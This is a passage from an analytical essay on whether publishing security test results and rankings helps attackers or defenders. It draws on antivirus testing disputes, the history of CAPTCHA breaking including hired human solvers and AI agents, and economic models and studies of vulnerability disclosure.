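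The author of a malware file can use a table showing which products caught it to decide which products to try to evade next. A product's overall score on a million files is almost no help in working out how to change one of them. Schouwenberg saw one possible exception among static tests. Tests of malware that rewrites itself as it spreads might reveal that a product handles this whole class badly. He added that anyone who needed a published test to learn this probably couldn't write such malware, though they might be able to buy it.

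Schouwenberg's example of attackers possibly learning from test results is Sober.K, one of a family of email worms. Testers had published how quickly each vendor detected earlier Sober worms. When Sober.K installed itself, it added random data to the end of its own file to slow detection. Schouwenberg thought it "quite possible" that the worm's author had been unhappy with the published response times.

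Schouwenberg offers this as speculation, and the evidence adds little support. A worm's author can tell without reading test results that antivirus products are stopping the worm, and making each copy of the file different is an obvious response. Showing that the results mattered would take the author's testimony or a change to the worm aimed at a weakness that only the test had revealed, and Schouwenberg reports neither.

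He also compares two defenses that watched for suspicious behavior. Around 2003 Symantec added one to its Norton products to stop email worms. It expected to update the defense within six months as the worms changed, but never had to. Kaspersky Lab launched its own in May 2006 and had to repair it six months later because new versions of LdPinch, a Russian family of Trojans, were getting past it.

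Schouwenberg suggests three reasons for the difference. Malware writers in 2006 worked for money, whereas many earlier ones had wanted fame. Kaspersky's product was popular in Russia, which LdPinch targeted. And Kaspersky seemed to have advertised its new feature more. Only the last involves publicity, which came from Kaspersky's own marketing, so the case doesn't support the view that independent rankings guide attackers.

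Schouwenberg worried most about dynamic tests because the flaws they exposed took longer to fix. A vendor could send out a description of a new malicious file in hours or even minutes, but fixing a hole in a behavior-based defense took weeks, so a published result about such a hole would stay useful to attackers for much longer. His employer stood to lose from bad publicity about its products, but anyone can check this argument by comparing the repair times.

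### What malware writers demonstrably used

There is much better evidence that malware writers tested products for themselves. They used multi-scanners, websites that run many antivirus products on an uploaded file and were intended for people who had a suspicious file. VirusTotal, one of these sites, was already finding more than 11,000 infected files a day in 2007. Some vendors gave these sites an old version of their scanner or asked for weaker settings, so that the results wouldn't reveal everything the product could catch.

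Public multi-scanners share uploaded files with antivirus companies, which is a drawback for criminals. In December 2008, Schouwenberg predicted a market for scanners that suited them better. According to the US Department of Justice, a service called Scan4You ran from at least 2009 until 2016 and promised its customers not to share their files. A federal jury convicted one of its operators, Ruslans Bondars, in May 2018, and a judge sentenced him to 14 years in prison that September. The department said that one customer had used Scan4You to test malware that later stole about 40 million payment card numbers from American stores.

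Private scanning continued after Scan4You. In May 2025, American, Dutch and Finnish authorities seized the websites of AVCheck and related services. The Department of Justice said that AVCheck let criminals check whether antivirus products would detect their malware, and that investigators had found data connecting the services to known ransomware groups.

These cases show that criminals will pay to learn which products detect their files. That supports the critics' general point that test results can help attackers. But a scanning service tests the attacker's own file on the day the attacker asks and keeps the result private, while a published ranking reports how products handled other people's files weeks or months earlier.

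A malware writer who spreads a file widely also gains little from knowing which product is weakest. The victims have already chosen their antivirus products, so the writer wants a file that gets past as many products as possible. Suppose each revised version has a 10% chance of escaping every popular scanner, independently of the others. Someone who tries 22 versions then has about a 90% chance of finding at least one that works. The writer can check each version with a multi-scanner and doesn't need the ranking, as the supporters argued about attackers who can run many trials with little effort.

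A detailed public test could still teach attackers something new about products that are hard to test privately. Attackers can easily scan a file themselves, but a scan doesn't show whether a product would stop the malware once it starts running, or whether a company's staff would notice an intruder moving through their network. Schouwenberg describes malware from 2008 that was so heavily disguised that a fast computer took about two minutes to unpack it, yet a two-year-old behavior-based defense could catch it. Most malware writers were concentrating on evading detection, which multi-scanners let them measure, and neglecting defenses that the scanners left out.

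Private testing by criminals also affects what a score means. Marx and Dessmann note that a brand-new file may escape every scanner because its author has revised it until none detects it. Such a file is already an adaptive attack, so antivirus testers only have to collect it, whereas image-classifier researchers have to design their own. Testers lose much of this advantage if they wait five months, because vendors have had time to add the file to their lists.

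### Running the malware, and withholding its name

Critics of the old tests wanted laboratories to run fresh malware on a protected computer, ideally delivered the way it would reach a victim, such as through an infected website. In such a dynamic test, every part of the product has a chance to stop the attack. But each trial takes so long that testers in 2008 used only dozens of samples.

A small test cannot rank close competitors reliably. Suppose one product stops 97% of attacks and another stops 94%, and a tester tries each against 100 attacks. If the outcomes are independent, the weaker product will score higher about 11% of the time, and the two will tie about 8% of the time. Dynamic tests measure something closer to what buyers care about, but they use fewer attacks, so chance affects the results more. Each attack also makes up more of the score, so publishing the result for each attack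 reveals more to malware writers.

Testers and vendors formed the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO) in 2008 to settle such questions. It began with two documents, one on the principles of testing and one on dynamic tests. eWeek reported that more than 40 security experts, testers and journalists took part in the discussions behind them. The first principle is that testing must not endanger the public. The principles also require testers to be open about their methods and to check that their samples are malicious, which addresses the problem of junk samples.

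Openness and safety can conflict when a tester decides whether to name the samples. AV-Comparatives planned to publish the names of the malware in its dynamic tests, and Virus Bulletin planned to mention at least the families. Schouwenberg preferred AV-Test's rule. AV-Test barred magazines from printing the files' names or digital fingerprints, but shared the fingerprints or the files with the vendors whose products it had tested. Vendors could then repair their products and challenge any sample that didn't belong in the test. Readers couldn't check the samples themselves, which Schouwenberg accepted as a modest loss.

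AMTSO later turned its guidance into a standard that assessors can check tests against. The standard doesn't forbid testers from telling vendors what is coming. According to AMTSO, testers don't have to give vendors the "answers" in advance, but they must disclose when only some vendors received information about a test. This rule keeps one vendor from getting a secret advantage, but it doesn't prevent overfitting when every vendor knows the same things.

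For example, AMTSO (2025) confirmed that AV-TEST's consumer tests from March and April 2025, which covered products from 14 vendors, complied with the standard. Only one vendor sent comments at the second stage, on behalf of three products, and it raised no concerns. Such a check can establish that a laboratory followed its published plan and treated vendors fairly, but it offers little evidence about whether a high score predicts protection from next month's malware.

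Vendors' influence on AMTSO has been contentious, and AMTSO has publicly denied being driven only by them. *The (testing) world turned upside down* (2017) describes AMTSO as a source of guidelines and, "somewhat less reliably," a mediator between vendors and testers, who are opposed but depend on each other. It also reports new conflicts after vendors of self-described "next-gen" antivirus products joined.

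### The vendors that left MITRE's test

The best-known recent dispute was over how much work a public test requires. MITRE, an American nonprofit that runs cybersecurity programs for the government, has publicly tested security products since 2019. Its yearly enterprise test covers software that monitors a company's computers for signs of a break-in. MITRE picks known attack groups, such as the LockBit ransomware gang in 2024, and imitates their methods step by step.

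MITRE openly hopes vendors will use its test to improve their products. Its chief technology officer, Charles Clancy, told Infosecurity Magazine for *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025) that vendors can upgrade their products before the test and again once they see the results. Because the attackers change every year, preparing for one round doesn't guarantee a good result in the next, and Clancy warned against comparing results from different years.

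MITRE doesn't publish a ranking either. Trifiletti, in *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*, says that it measures how each product stands up to attackers' behavior. Vendors compete over the results anyway. Palo Alto Networks advertised that its product had achieved "100% technique-level detections" two rounds in a row. An analyst quoted by SecurityWeek said that a vendor claiming 100% was probably showing only the results that suited it, using settings that no real company would use, or treating a learning exercise as a contest.

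Participation then fell from 30 vendors in 2022 to 29 in 2023, 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025, by Techzine's count. Microsoft, which had promoted its results as recently as December 2024, announced in June 2025 that it would not take part that year. SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks followed in September. All three said they wanted to use the resources for product development.

Clancy conceded that the test took a lot of work and that MITRE might have made it too hard. MITRE had also let its yearly forum with vendors lapse. A product manager at ManageEngine, another security company, pointed to two changes. In 2024 MITRE began recording how many alerts each product produced, which made it harder for a product to look good by flagging everything. In 2025 it tested attacks on cloud systems for the first time. An engineering director at CrowdStrike, a competitor that took part in 2025, called the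 evaluations "vendor theater" in which companies spent heavily to win publicity instead of improving security.

None of the three vendors said that attackers were using the results, though this would have been a natural reason to give, since MITRE had for years published the kind of detail that worried Schouwenberg. Their departure is therefore poor evidence that attackers use rankings as a roadmap. It fits better with the complaint that public tests reward preparation, but it also fits with vendors avoiding a harder test, because a company that has just advertised a perfect score can't do better in the next round and may well do worse.

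Vendors can leave a voluntary test when it becomes more demanding, which gives the organizer a reason to keep it easy, as Marx and Dessmann suspected of the WildList's owner. When several well-known vendors leave together and blame the workload, buyers can't tell whether any of them expected to do badly.

The vendors didn't abandon public testing altogether. Microsoft's product was in AV-Comparatives' *Business Security Test March-June 2026* (2026), which covered 16 vendors, and in a test that the British laboratory SE Labs published in May 2026. Palo Alto Networks earned a certificate in AV-Comparatives' *EDR-Detection-Validation Certification Test 2026* (2026), which covers the same kind of product as MITRE's enterprise test but publicly lists only the products that pass. Vendors whose products fail get detailed feedback in private. Outsiders who don't know which vendors entered can't tell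 whether a missing product failed or was never tested. Keeping failures private protects vendors from embarrassment and hides weak products from attackers, but it also hides them from buyers.

MITRE has tried to repair its relations with vendors. It had promised to bring back the vendor forum, and in February 2026 it set up an advisory council. SE Labs announced a rival program, PIVOT, on September 15, 2026. *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* (Poireault, 2026) lists Broadcom, CrowdStrike, Fortinet, Palo Alto Networks and Sophos among the participants. In PIVOT, a team of hackers imitates government-backed groups and criminal gangs, and follows each attack to the end to see how far it gets before the product stops it.

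In PIVOT, vendors and the public see different information at different times. SE Labs ran a private pilot and used the vendors' comments to refine the test. For the current round, it has promised to publish the full results for every vendor. Analysts at two research firms, Gartner and Forrester, can examine the evidence first, so readers don't have to rely on SE Labs alone. Vendors also learn of gaps in their products before publication. Testing was due to end in October 2026 and the results are due in January 2027, so vendors have about three months to fix the gaps that the final test attacks exposed.

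## CAPTCHAs: a defense designed to be public

The researchers who introduced the CAPTCHA in 2000 wanted everyone to be able to study it, whereas some antivirus vendors gave public scanning sites weaker versions of their products so that outsiders couldn't learn everything the products caught. CAPTCHA stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart." Von Ahn, Blum and Langford explain in *Telling Humans and Computers Apart Automatically* (2004) that "public" refers to the test's code and data. They treat this openness as a security guarantee, meaning that a program that passes should be hard to write even for someone who knows exactly how the test works. Only the random numbers used to generate each puzzle stay secret, like the key in Kerckhoffs's principle.

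One of their examples, PIX, shows six pictures of the same kind of object and asks what they are. If PIX's picture collection is public, a program can look up the answer. Hiding the collection would break the rule, so they suggest randomly distorting every picture before showing it.

A year earlier, von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, in *CAPTCHA*, had explained why a secret collection wasn't good enough. They imagined a test that asks whether a paragraph makes sense and takes its sensible paragraphs from a secret book. It might work for a while, but anyone who got hold of the book could pass without any advance in AI. Their definition rules this out by tying the test to an AI problem:

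if a program passes more often than some low rate η, it can be used to solve a hard AI problem

A problem counts as hard if no current program solves it and AI researchers agree that it is difficult to solve. The guarantee therefore lasts only until someone solves the problem, and the paper acknowledges that many AI researchers expect all such problems to be solved eventually.

Until then, a site can widen any gap between people and programs by requiring several correct answers. If people pass 90% of the time and a program passes 10% of the time, requiring two in a row reduces those rates to 81% and 1%.

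### Who gains when a CAPTCHA breaks

Von Ahn and colleagues called this a "win-win situation" because either the CAPTCHA holds and sites can keep programs out, or it breaks and somebody has solved a useful AI problem. Their example was a program by the researchers Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik that passed the test used at Yahoo more than 80% of the time, which was significant progress in reading text.

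However, the benefits and harms fall on different people. Researchers benefit, and so does anyone who later uses better text recognition. Yahoo has to replace its test, other people receive spam from accounts that programs have opened, and honest visitors may face harder puzzles. Boing Boing (2005) noted that visually impaired people already had a very hard time with the puzzles.

The 2003 paper gives one reason to expect the loss from a broken CAPTCHA to be limited. Someone who breaks a cipher may be able to read years of old messages, but a new CAPTCHA solver can't change the result of a test that a site gave last month. The site can also switch to a different AI problem, as long as a suitable one remains.

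Breaking a CAPTCHA advances AI only if the underlying problem is useful, as the 2003 paper says, and if whoever solves it shares the solution. A spammer has good reason to keep a working program private.

Some attacks break a CAPTCHA without solving its AI problem. Caine and Hengartner tested the CAPTCHA of a large American ticket seller in their 2007 paper, *The AI Hardness of CAPTCHAs does not imply Robust Network Security*. All 40 of their simulated attacks succeeded because of a flaw in how the seller's servers exchanged messages. A ticket scalper could have used the same flaw without advancing AI. Caine and Hengartner concluded that a hard AI problem is necessary for a secure CAPTCHA but not sufficient.

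### An early list of weak CAPTCHAs

In 2005 Sam Hocevar, a French developer, released PWNtcha, a program that solved several vendors' CAPTCHAs with varying accuracy. Its stated goal, quoted in Shostack + Friends' *Released!* (2005), was "to demonstrate the inefficiency of many captcha implementations." The blogger who reported the release hoped someone would build the program into his browser, so at least one legitimate user saw a public attack as a convenience.

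Atwood's *Captchas Compared and Critiqued* describes what appears to be Hocevar's accompanying list, which compared many CAPTCHAs and commented on their strengths and weaknesses. Some of the "best" carried a warning that people couldn't always solve them. A puzzle that nobody can read would top a list based only on resistance to programs, just as a filter that blocks everything would top a ranking based only on blocked attacks.

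Little is known about the list's effect. It reached at least one CAPTCHA maker, Jeff Atwood, who had written a CAPTCHA tool for other programmers and heard of the list from a reader. He found it thorough but thought the growing use of CAPTCHAs proved they worked. Nobody seems to have measured whether sites replaced the CAPTCHAs that did badly, or whether spammers targeted them.

Spammers did attack CAPTCHAs with good reputations. In November 2007, Atwood called those of Google, Hotmail and Yahoo "unbreakable." A few months later, his Coding Horror post *CAPTCHA is Dead, Long Live CAPTCHA!* (2008) reported that spammers had broken all three. Their programs got past Google's about 20% of the time. Spammers wanted the free email accounts these companies offered, which was reason enough to attack them without a list of easier targets. Atwood's blog still kept spam out with a puzzle he called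 "ridiculously simple," because nobody had a financial reason to write a program to solve it.

### A dollar per thousand

Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues argued in *Re: CAPTCHAs* (2010) that software was a poor way to make money from breaking CAPTCHAs. In most security contests, attackers produce new attacks and defenders have the harder job of recognizing them. CAPTCHAs reverse these roles, because a site can quickly change its puzzles and the attacker then has to learn to recognize the new ones.

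Motoyama and colleagues bought Xrumer, a program for posting spam on forums. A version released in October 2008 could solve the standard CAPTCHAs of several major message boards. The boards' makers changed their puzzles, and by 2010 Xrumer could solve only one major board's standard test. The operator of a CAPTCHA-solving business told the researchers that he had dabbled in automated solving and found it "a big waste of time."

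His business paid people instead. Such services charged as little as $1 per 1,000 CAPTCHAs. Workers received as little as $0.50 per 1,000, down from as much as $10 in 2007. Seven of the eight services that Motoyama and colleagues tested answered 86% to 89% of puzzles correctly, and the median response across all eight took 14 seconds. At $0.50 per 1,000, a program that cost $10,000 to write would have to solve 20 million puzzles before it saved any money.

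Spammers can get past a CAPTCHA by hiring people to solve it. The test works as designed, since a person did answer, but the spammer still gets the account. This doesn't advance AI, so the win-win argument doesn't apply.

A CAPTCHA still imposes a cost, though a small one. Using another study's estimate that a spam message earned about $0.00001, Motoyama and colleagues worked out how many messages would pay for one solved puzzle:

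$0.001 per puzzle / $0.00001 per message = 100 messages

A site could make spamming unprofitable by closing each spammer's account before it sends its hundredth message. On this view, a CAPTCHA is worth having if it discourages the least profitable abuse and gives the site time to catch the rest.

### Fifteen popular sites

Motoyama and colleagues believed that careful defenders had largely beaten CAPTCHA-solving software. Bursztein, Martin and Mitchell (2011), in *Text-based CAPTCHA Strengths and Weaknesses*, showed that software could still solve the CAPTCHAs on many popular sites. They built a single tool and tested it on 15 CAPTCHAs then in use. Their results amounted to a public ranking of named sites.

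| Tool's success rate | CAPTCHAs |
|---|---|
| 0% | Google, reCAPTCHA |
| 1–10% | Baidu, Skyrock |
| 10–24% | CNN, Digg |
| 25–49% | eBay, Reddit, Slashdot, Wikipedia |
| 50% or more | Authorize, Blizzard, Captcha.net, Megaupload, NIH |

Bursztein and colleagues counted a CAPTCHA as broken if a program could solve 1% of its puzzles. Earlier designers had aimed for no more than one success in 10,000 attempts, which Bursztein's team thought too ambitious. How much harm a 1% success rate does depends on how many tries an attacker gets. Many forums blocked an internet address after five to seven failures, according to Motoyama and colleagues. In five independent tries, a program that solves 1% of puzzles has about a 5% chance of getting through, and one that solves 25% has about a 76% chance. Either rate could be enough for spammers who control thousands of hijacked computers.

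The two zeros did not prove strength. Motoyama and colleagues had tested a different program, which solved 30% of reCAPTCHA's puzzles from early 2008 and 18% of those from late 2009. reCAPTCHA had changed its puzzles again by January 24, 2010, about six weeks after a blog reported that the program existed. Its perfect score in 2011 may be due as much to prompt repairs as to its original design.

The 2011 paper offered recommendations to both CAPTCHA designers and attackers. Designers had little time to use theirs, because by 2014 automated tools could read distorted text with more than 99% accuracy, according to Searles and Tsudik (2023) in *Observing CAPTCHAS "in the Wild"*.

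### Would secrecy have saved Asirra?

Microsoft researchers had already tried a different kind of puzzle, *Asirra*, which asked visitors to pick out the cats from 12 photographs of cats and dogs (Elson, Douceur and colleagues, 2007). In user studies, people solved it in under 30 seconds 99.6% of the time. The researchers expected programs to have at most a 1 in 54,000 chance of solving it unless machine vision improved dramatically.

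The photographs came from a collection of three million held by Petfinder, a website that finds homes for animals. Asirra had to keep its labeled collection secret because, as with PIX, a program with a copy could have looked up the answers. Because it depended on this secrecy, Asirra was not a CAPTCHA under the 2003 definition.

A program that correctly labels each of the 12 photographs with probability p, independently of the others, passes with probability p^12. Guessing gives it a 1 in 4,096 chance. The figure of 1 in 54,000 presumably reflects Asirra's extra safeguards. Vision experts in an informal poll thought that even 60% accuracy would be hard to beat without a major advance, according to a description of Asirra's images on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data. At 60%, a program would pass about 0.2% of the time.

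*Machine Learning Attacks Against the Asirra CAPTCHA* (Golle, 2008) described a classifier that labeled photographs correctly 82.7% of the time and could therefore pass 10.3% of the tests. Keeping the photograph collection secret offered little protection, because the classifier had learned general differences between cats and dogs and didn't need to have seen a particular photograph before. Asirra also had to show 12 photographs to everyone who took the test, which gave attackers a steady supply of examples.

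More secrecy might have stopped some other attacks. Wagner (2008), in *Re: confirming it's a person*, pointed out that Petfinder's pictures were also public. *Side-channel attack on labeling CAPTCHAs* reports a shortcut that needed no advance in image recognition and was found by studying a sample of images that Asirra's makers had released.

Keeping Asirra's image collection secret did not help against hired workers. Microsoft began using Asirra on one of its sites on December 8, 2009, and within about five weeks a solving service supported it. In a test by Motoyama and colleagues, the service solved 46.5% of the puzzles correctly. It charged $4 per 1,000, twice its usual price. If customers also paid for wrong answers, 1,000 correct ones cost about $8.60, nearly four times as much as for ordinary CAPTCHAs. Asirra made attacks more expensive because its puzzles took workers longer and were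 harder to solve.

So secrecy was necessary for Asirra but not enough. If its makers had published the labeled collection, anyone could have beaten it almost at once. Keeping it private forced attackers to recognize animals, and Golle could do that about a year later. He thought sites could still use Asirra, but only with at least one of the safeguards its makers had proposed.

### Programs overtake people

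Searles and Tsudik had 1,400 people solve 14,000 CAPTCHAs of the kinds then in use, and compared the results with those of published attacks. The table leaves out two kinds of CAPTCHA for which they had no human accuracy figures.

| CAPTCHA | People: accuracy | Programs: accuracy | People: seconds | Programs: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA, clicking a box | 71–85% | 100% | 3.1–4.9 | 1.4 |
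| reCAPTCHA, choosing images | 81% | 85% | 15–26 | 17.5 |
| hCAPTCHA | 71–81% | 98% | 18–32 | 14.9 |
| Distorted text | 50–84% | 99.8% | 9–15.3 | under 1 |

The comparison isn't entirely fair. The figures for programs come from separate studies over several years, and researchers seldom publish attacks that fail. Searles and Tsudik didn't know the right answers for distorted text, so they measured how often people agreed with each other. But even roughly equal accuracy would be bad for a CAPTCHA, because requiring several correct answers only helps when people are more accurate than programs. If hCAPTCHA required three correct answers in a row, people would pass between 36% and 53% of the time and the program about 94% of the time.

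Making the puzzles harder also drives people away. In a follow-up study, 174 of 574 paid participants quit before finishing. Those who encountered the CAPTCHAs while creating an account were more than twice as likely to quit as those who had simply agreed to solve some.

General-purpose AI agents at first had more trouble than the specialized programs in the table. *Open CaptchaWorld (2025)* tested them on 20 types of interactive puzzle and found that the best performed far below human level. A newer study's system solved 85.4% of puzzles across 16 types and got better with use, according to the abstract, which the security writer Bruce Schneier reproduced in *Training AIs to Solve CAPTCHAs* (October 2026).

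That study also simulated a year-long contest in which a site revised its images every month to defeat the solver, and the solver recovered every time. In 2010 a site could make a solver worthless by changing its puzzles, because a skilled programmer then had to start again. A solver that retrains itself removes most of that advantage. A real site could make bigger changes than the simulated one, though the solver usually learned unfamiliar types of puzzle after one or two encounters.

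Some puzzles still stop strong models. Schneier (2026), in *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*, quotes a news report about a Claude model so capable that its developer, Anthropic, restricts access to it. The model had to find the shape that didn't match the others, and it went over the same images until the test expired. A single transcript is little evidence of how often such models fail, but this one shows that a time limit can stop a solver that might eventually find the answer.

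Public comparisons have changed since PWNtcha. *Open CaptchaWorld* ranks agents instead of CAPTCHAs, and treats the puzzles as obstacles to legitimate tasks. *COGNITION (2025)* includes its test data and recorded results, and *CaptchaArena (2026)* offers a large dataset for training agents on interactive CAPTCHAs. Spammers can also use such material, as can defenders. In the study that Schneier reproduced, for example, a site could use the publicly released part of the solver to design images that cut that part's accuracy to 0% until it was retrained.

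### From open puzzles to hidden scores

Many sites no longer rely on the puzzle alone. Services such as Google's reCAPTCHA analyze a visitor's behavior and decide whether to ask for more than a click. In the study by Searles and Tsudik, 85% of participants saw only the click test at reCAPTCHA's easy setting, and 71% did at the hard setting. Google doesn't tell the site's owner which visitors got which test. Searles and Tsudik call such schemes a "black box (i.e., not public)" and say the name CAPTCHA no longer fits.

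Hidden scoring has advantages. People solved the click test in a median of 3.7 seconds, the shortest time for any type, and liked it best. Attackers can see exactly what an open puzzle requires, but with a hidden score they have to guess what gave them away, and the operator can change the rules without telling anyone. Operators can also use behavior to detect hired workers, who pass a puzzle just as other people do. By 2010 Google was already asking for confirmation by text message when, for example, several new accounts came from one address.

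But a secret rule is safe only if attackers can't work it out by trial and error, and every attempt at a CAPTCHA gives them some feedback. Published attacks had already passed reCAPTCHA's click test 100% of the time. Google may have changed its scoring since then, but outsiders can't easily tell. Searles and Tsudik concluded that behavioral CAPTCHAs, like the older kinds, could no longer tell people from programs.

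Secrecy also makes it hard for buyers to choose. Two vendors in the study, Geetest and Arkose, gave no information on accuracy, so Searles and Tsudik couldn't compare how often their tests accepted real people. A site choosing between them, like a buyer in a market for lemons, can't judge quality before it buys. Visitors whom the system wrongly suspects are even worse off, because they can't find out why. On its own, the click test didn't clear 15% to 29% of the study's human participants.

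Hidden scoring also gives up the benefit that von Ahn and colleagues expected from breaking a CAPTCHA. A program that beats an undisclosed rule has not solved a problem that anyone stated in advance, and other researchers may learn nothing from it.

### Publication, better vision or cheap labor?

CAPTCHAs have become much weaker since 2000, but publishing their designs probably had little to do with it. Bursztein and colleagues worked from 11,000 puzzles collected from each site. Any determined attacker could have done the same even if the code were secret, because a CAPTCHA has to show its puzzles to strangers.

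The effect of publishing attacks is harder to judge. Spammers did not need a public list to find the Google, Hotmail and Yahoo tests they broke in 2008, and reCAPTCHA's quick change in 2010 suggests that a published attack can help the defender. But spammers may also have copied published programs unnoticed. None of these studies counts the fake accounts on a site before and after someone published an attack on its CAPTCHA.

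Progress in machine vision best explains why programs caught up with people. In 2010 a specialized program solved at most 30% of reCAPTCHA's puzzles, while people solved 75% to 90%. Much of the later progress came from general research, and today's vision models can solve many puzzles without special training. But some published attacks also advanced machine vision. Mori and Malik's attack on Yahoo's CAPTCHA improved how programs read text, as von Ahn and colleagues had hoped such attacks would. Nobody knows how much work like this contributed to later vision research.

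Cheap labor had undermined CAPTCHAs before programs got better at solving them, though it doesn't explain why the programs improved. Even if machine vision hadn't improved after 2010 and nobody had published another attack, a spammer could still have bought 1,000 solutions for a dollar. Searles and Tsudik report that some bot operators were still paying people to solve CAPTCHAs in 2023. They don't say what share those workers solved, so it isn't clear how far software has replaced them.

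## Does publishing a weakness help attackers or defenders more?

For ordinary software, unlike CAPTCHAs, researchers have counted attacks before and after a weakness became public. Public records often show when a flaw became known and when the maker released a patch. Researchers have also developed theories about who should gain from publication.

### When openness helps both sides equally

Anderson proved in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) that, under ideal conditions, making flaws easier to find helps attackers and defenders equally. The proof starts from the observation that testers of large programs find the obvious bugs first and take longer to find each one after that. After t hours of testing and repair, the remaining bugs cause failures at a rate of about K/t, where K depends on the quality of the original code.

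Suppose the maker now closes the system, for example by hiding its source code, so that every bug takes λ times as long to find. This slows attackers down by a factor of λ. But it slows the maker's testers too, so their t hours achieve only what t/λ hours would have achieved on an open system:

open system: attackers find flaws at a rate of about K/t

closed system: attackers find flaws at a rate of about (1/λ) × K/(t/λ) = K/t

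If λ is 5, 10,000 hours of testing on the closed system remove only as many bugs as 2,000 hours on the open one. The closed system therefore has more bugs left for attackers to find, but each takes five times as long to find, and the two effects cancel out.

*Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent*, Anderson's later version of the argument, lists the conditions it depends on. The program must have enough bugs for averages to be meaningful, the bugs must be independent of each other, people must find them at random, and the maker must fix each one as soon as somebody finds it. Anderson didn't think real systems meet these conditions. He wanted people to examine how a particular system departs from them, because that determines whether attackers or defenders gain.

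Vendors are often slow to fix flaws. One study found that IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe software the eighth time customers reported them. Anderson's team once gave a vendor nine months' notice before publishing a flaw, and the vendor spent the whole time arguing about which department was to blame. Until a flaw is fixed, publishing it can help attackers immediately, but it helps defenders only if they can protect themselves some other way.

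Bugs are often related, which can help attackers or defenders. The security processors that banks use to protect cash machine PINs attracted little outside attention for years. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. But many operating system flaws were of one type, stack overflows, so makers could develop tools against the whole type at once.

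The most important assumption for leaderboards is that bugs are discovered at random. Anderson notes that a program can seem very reliable after one person has tested it extensively, then show several bugs as soon as a second person tries it. Like a single tester with fixed habits, a fixed attack set can miss weaknesses that a different attacker would find.

*Is open source security a myth* compared 17 widely used open and closed software packages and found no significant difference in how people disclosed flaws or how vendors patched them. This is consistent with the theorem's prediction, but the study compared records of flaws and patches, so it can't show whether attackers did equally well against both kinds of software.

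### Defenses that attackers can try repeatedly

*A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, by the legal scholar Peter Swire (2004), sorts cases by how much disclosure helps attackers and defenders. Swire started from two slogans that can't both be right everywhere. Computer security experts say "there is no security through obscurity", while soldiers in the Second World War learned that "loose lips sink ships".

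| | Disclosure helps defenders little | Disclosure helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Disclosure helps attackers little** | Public domain: the information is already easy to get | Open source: outsiders find and repair flaws |
| **Disclosure helps attackers a lot** | Military: the enemy learns where the defenses are | Information sharing: defenders need the facts, but so do attackers |

Swire attributes the difference between software and war mainly to how often an attacker can try. A hidden land mine works because the first soldier who steps on it can't try again. A hidden trick in a program that anyone can buy is much weaker, because an attacker can easily run the program many times and learn from each failure.

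On a security mailing list, the hacker Dave Aitel pushed this point further, objecting that an attacker can run any program as many times as necessary (Aitel 2004, in *Security & Obscurity*). Swire replied that this isn't always possible, because the program may be running on someone else's computer, where the attacker doesn't have continuous access.

Each description fits some ranked defenses. Attackers can test an antivirus scanner as often as they like, but the developer of an online AI model can close the account of anyone who sends suspicious prompts.

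Swire concludes that disclosure helps defenders more when there are many of them, when nobody can reach them without also reaching attackers, and when no one has the authority to order them to fix things. Buyers of security products fit this well, but makers don't, because a leaderboard's organizer usually knows who the makers are and can write to them privately. Swire's reasoning therefore supports publishing overall results more strongly than publishing the attacks, which makers can get without the public seeing them.

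### A case for keeping quiet

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), the security engineer Eric Rescorla doubted that people should look for flaws at all. He asks what a well-meaning researcher should do after discovering a flaw that nobody else seems to know about. If the researcher reports it, the maker publishes a patch, and attackers then learn of the flaw and exploit it on computers whose owners haven't installed the patch. If the researcher stays silent, there may be no attacks. But if a criminal finds the same flaw, the criminal exploits it privately for a while, and the public attacks follow anyway.

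If p is the chance that a criminal rediscovers the flaw, reporting it reduces the expected cost of attacks only when:

p × (cost of private attacks + cost of public attacks) > cost of public attacks

For example, if private attacks would cost $25 million and public ones $100 million, p has to be above 80%.

Rescorla tried to estimate p from a public database of flaws. If researchers were using up the flaws in a program, they should find fewer as it got older. He grouped flaws by the year makers introduced them, from 1997 to 2000, and found a clear decline only for 1999. When he pooled all the data, in a way he knew would exaggerate the decline, the supply of flaws still took years to halve. He concluded that most programs contain so many flaws that two people seldom find the same one, and that there was little evidence that disclosure was worthwhile.

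Rescorla's argument depends heavily on whether people search for flaws at random. He inferred that rediscovery was rare from the apparently large supply of flaws, without measuring it directly. But two people who use the same tools on the same new code may well find the same flaw, even if thousands of others remain. Rescorla accepted that some flaws are obvious enough for several people to find.

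Rescorla also left out any effect on software makers' behavior. Supporters of disclosure say embarrassment leads makers to write safer software. Rescorla replied that there was no good evidence for this, but if the supporters are right, his calculation omits a benefit that lasts long after the attacks on any single flaw have ended.

### Counting attacks before and after publication

*Before We Knew It*, by Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraș (2012), measured how attacks changed after flaws were disclosed. They searched records of files downloaded to 11 million computers for malicious files that had appeared before the flaws they exploited became public. They found 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure, for an average of 312 days. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000.

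In these figures, public exploitation was far larger than private exploitation, as Rescorla expected. But they undermine the part of his argument that relied on criminals' secrets leaking after an estimated month or so, because these secrets lasted around ten times as long.

The increase doesn't show how much harm disclosure caused. Private attacks often target a few valuable victims, so a huge percentage increase can start from a handful of computers. Criminals were also already using all 18 flaws, and without disclosure the victims would have had no patch to install. The study can't show what would have happened to flaws that no criminal had found. It also can't separate the effect of announcing a flaw from that of releasing the patch, which attackers can study to work out what the flaw was.

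Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, tried to separate these effects. They used 14 honeypots, computers with no legitimate use, so any traffic reaching them is suspicious. They followed 328 randomly chosen flaws through nine periods of about a week each between November 2002 and December 2003. Some flaws were still secret, some were public but had no patch, and the rest were public and patched.

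The study's simplest comparison suggested that publishing a flaw increased attacks and that patching it afterward reduced them. However, the calculation contains a sign error. Between the third and fourth periods, average daily attacks on published flaws fell from 2.24 to 0.28, but the study's table lists this as a rise of 1.96. The table below shows the comparison recalculated from the study's averages, along with a regression that compares each flaw with itself over time.

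| Change in attacks per computer per day | Publishing a secret flaw | Patching a published flaw |
|---|---|---|
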